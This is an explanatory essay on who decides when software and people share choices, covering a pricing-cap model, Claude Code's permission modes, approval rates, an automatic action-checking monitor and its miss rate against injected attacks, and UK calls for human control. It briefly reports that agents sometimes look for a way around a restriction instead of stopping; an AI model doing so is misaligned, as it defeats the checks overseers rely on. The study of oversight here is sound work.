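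The authority of the person who decides has to include freedom from pressure. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared, and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices and had the power to stop them. The EDPS reports that many approved them without proper review because targets rewarded them for issuing more notices. More training would not have solved that, and it probably would not change the recruiters and lenders who put their company's interests first.

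These replies explain past failures well, but they could explain any failure, since an agency could always have given more training. To make a convincing case, defenders should say in advance which conditions are sufficient and then test them, which is close to what Green asks for. An agency could do this by mixing 100 known mistakes into its reviewers' ordinary work, which would let it estimate the share they catch to within about 10 percentage points. It would have to remove the planted cases before they affected anyone and repeat the test after each major system update. The delay to Article 14 gives providers and agencies another year to do this before the duty begins.

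## AI agents: people set the limits and the software chooses

A loan officer who works under a maximum set by an algorithm still makes the final choice. With pricing software and AI agents, a person often sets the limits in advance and the software makes each choice within them.

### A manager's limit on a pricing algorithm

Chen, Hu and Li (2022) study this arrangement in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, using a mathematical model of a petrol station. Software recommends a price based on past sales and other data. The manager can't see how the software works but knows the local market, and sets a cap, a floor or both. If the recommended price falls outside this range, the station charges the nearest price inside it.

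Rotman Insights Hub's *'Don't fire the humans.' Why people are still needed through AI's boom*, an article from the researchers' business school, gives an example. A station's manager thinks the price should rise by 3 to 7%. The software proposes 10%, so the price goes up by 7%, the manager's upper limit. If the software had proposed 5%, the station would have raised the price by 5%.

Suppose that overpricing costs the station as much as underpricing by the same amount. If the best increase was 6%, the manager's 7% cap reduces the error from 4 percentage points to 1. If it was 9%, the cap increases the error from 1 point to 2. The cap helps when the best increase is below 8.5%, halfway between the cap and the software's 10% proposal. A manager's range can therefore exclude the best price and still help, as long as the software's proposal is further from that price than the cap is.

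In delegation theory, the designer limits people's choices because their aims differ from the designer's. Here, the software is designed to maximize profit, which is also the manager's goal, and the limit only guards against the software's mistakes. A price range that always contains the best price can never make the result worse. But a very wide range never takes effect, and a narrow one may exclude good prices.

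### When more data makes the limit useless

Chen and colleagues show that a manager's limit usually stops helping if the software keeps improving with data and the manager's judgement doesn't. Suppose the software estimates the best price by averaging past observations, each typically off by $1. The average is typically off by 20 cents with 25 observations and by 1 cent with 10,000. A cap set 10 cents below the best price improves the average result with 25 observations, even though it rules out the best price, but makes the result worse with 10,000.

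More data doesn't cure every fault, though, and the paper identifies three situations in which a limit can keep helping.

**The software has no data on competitors' prices.** Suppose a station sells 20 − 3p + q thousand gallons a day when it charges p dollars and its rival charges q. In the past, the two prices always moved together, so software that is given only p estimates sales as 20 − 2p. It underestimates how many customers a higher price would drive away, and recommends $5. If the rival charges $4, the station takes in $45,000 a day at $5 and $48,000 if the manager matches the rival. But if the rival drops to $2, matching reduces the station's revenue from $35,000 to $32,000. Neither these figures nor the model includes costs. The rule "never charge more than the rival" therefore helps unless the rival's price is very low, below $2.50 in this example.

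**The software uses the wrong formula for demand.** It may assume that sales fall along a straight line as the price rises, when the real relationship is a curve. A manager can find the price that has earned the most so far and restrict the software to the range between the next lower and next higher prices tried. This catches large errors but can miss moderate ones. In the paper's example, the best price is 4 and the manager's range is 4 to 6. The straight-line formula gives about 5.05, which falls within that range, so the limit has no effect and the firm earns about 5% less than it could.

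**The data contain errors.** If a tenth of the records are 50 cents too high, the software's predictions will be 5 cents too high, however many records it has. A cap then does no harm if it is at most 5 cents below the highest correct value.

All these results are proofs about simple statistical software, and no real managers took part. Better software could fix each fault, for example by collecting rivals' prices or fitting a curve. Chen told Rotman Insights Hub that combining AI with business sense would give the best results "at least for the next few decades". The paper doesn't support a forecast that long, because the limit helps only while the software has faults that a manager can correct.

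### What an agent may do without asking

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it do things such as edit files, run programs and send messages. People can limit a price to a range because it is a single number, but an agent can take many kinds of action, so people limit it with permissions instead.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a well-documented example. People also use it for office work. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), writing and data analysis grew from about 10% of sessions in October 2025 to 20% in April 2026. Its permissions fall into three groups:

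- Some actions run freely. The agent can generally read files without interrupting the user, as Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, explains.
- Others need approval. Under the original settings, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes, the agent asks before it changes any file or runs any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).
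- A few are off limits. In a newer mode, the agent may not send a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave the mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own bans.

Many users loosen the permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

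### Users approve 97% of requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. As with the warnings on infusion pumps, that figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably for safe, routine actions. But when the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time.

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 hired professional testers. Once in each session, it changed the text of a permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

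An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the check had let through, so using both would have raised the total only to 943.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no real consequences, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also benefits commercially if its agent works longer without interruption. These weaknesses could explain some of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but probably not most of it. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the automatic check blocks safe ones.

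Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Why automatic checks took over

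On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

In Anthropic's version, a second AI program checks each action before it runs and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. If the program blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

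The automatic check also makes mistakes. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were harder to detect than most real problems, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

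Some control also passes from the user to the developer. Users can add rules, but Anthropic designed the program that determines which actions count as destructive. A user who never looks at the settings relies on the company's judgement of what is too risky.

### Frequent interruptions or inattentive approval

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. If it asks the user about every action and each answer takes 5 seconds, the user spends 83 minutes answering. Late in a session, testers stopped only 5% of dangerous actions. At that rate, the user would miss an average of 9.5 of the 10.

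Now suppose an automatic check picks out 50 suspicious actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones, and the agent asks only about those 50. The user spends about 4 minutes answering and, if they catch dangerous actions at the 17% rate from early in a session, stops about 1.4 of the 8. People would probably do better, because about one request in six is dangerous, which makes the requests worth reading. Blocking all 50 would stop the 8 dangerous actions but also 42 harmless ones, and the agent would have to find another route or give up.

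So asking less often helps, but on these figures it doesn't turn users into reliable guards.

An agent could also ask for approval only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask about 8 of every 1,000 actions. But an AI model classified these actions, and a harmful action that it misclassified as reversible would go ahead without approval.

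### How experienced users supervise

New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, that figure exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work that the agent does after one instruction.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and says that these users don't intervene much more often. Four extra interruptions per 100 turns is indeed small compared with the number of approvals they no longer give. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. About a third of interruptions supply missing technical information or correct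 the agent, while 17% happen because it is slow, stuck or doing too much.

Interruptions also come too late for some mistakes. A user who sees the agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but stopping an agent after it has emailed a customer doesn't unsend the email. Watching the agent therefore works best alongside a hard limit on irreversible actions.

### Who should choose as AI improves

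People who want software to make more of the choices cite speed and scale first. A single instruction to Claude Code sets off about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. If a person had to approve every action, an agent running 100 such tasks overnight would need someone awake to give about 1,000 approvals. The same objection applies to systems in which an algorithm narrows the options and a person picks one, because a person must still decide every case.

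They also argue that people have less and less to add. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares professional forecasters with AI bots. In its summer 2026 comparison, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

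Some people still have an advantage. Professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the previous season. A similar conclusion about people with exceptional forecasting records appears in the title of a separate Forecasting Research Institute analysis, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

These results matter for the petrol station because the manager's range is a kind of forecast. If software predicts as well as the manager, a range based on the manager's predictions adds little.

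But many decisions, unlike a forecasting contest, have no agreed right answer. Suppose a storm cuts off a town's fuel supply, and the software correctly calculates that $9 a gallon would earn the most. A manager could accept that calculation and still refuse to charge desperate people more than $5. The model by Chen and colleagues measures only profit, so it would count this cap purely as a loss. The paper leaves fairness and ethics to future research. Such a limit keeps its purpose as the software gets better at maximising profit, and may become more important.

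Values are one of the main reasons for keeping people in control. On November 30, 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that elected governments must shape the future of AI. Under the proposed agreement, developers would disclose risks, report incidents quickly, and let independent experts check how they manage those risks.

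Another reason is that the software is unreliable. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had warned Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Agents sometimes look for a way around a restriction instead of stopping, so a written instruction is a weaker limit than a technical block.

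Burnham was mainly concerned with AI that could improve itself without human direction. He proposed that people be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, which doesn't require them to approve every action. An agent that works within limits could meet that standard if somebody is watching and can stop it. Anthropic argues against laws that would make people approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its experiment with the testers supports it.

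Accountability depends on how well the person understands what the limits allow. A manager who lets software raise a price by 3 to 7% has considered every price it can choose, and can fairly answer for any of them. A developer who lets an agent run any shell command has considered almost none of the possible results. The developer may still be legally responsible for what the agent does, but did not choose it in any meaningful sense.

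It also matters whether a person can express what they know as a limit beforehand. It is easy to write a rule such as "Never send customer records outside the company", but hard to write one that covers the whoosh the Nairobi clinical officer heard in an infant's heart. In such cases a person has to make the choice, or at least tell the software what they have noticed.

An agent's work is harder to check in some fields than in others. A programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, while checking a legal argument may take as much expertise as writing it. Limits that work well for coding agents may therefore give too little protection in law or medicine.

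Coding agents already mix the two arrangements. Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a Claude Code session, but only 20% of those about how to do it. When the agent stops on its own, it most often does so to offer the user a choice between several approaches, so in those cases the software sets the options and the person chooses.

The user's knowledge still makes a difference. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in confirmed success, compared with 28 to 33% when the user seemed to have at least intermediate knowledge. Anthropic compared similar kinds of work, but an AI model judged both the users' expertise and the results, so a user who wrote clearer instructions may have looked more expert. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than a background in programming. In sessions that produced code, people in other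 occupations succeeded almost as often as software engineers.
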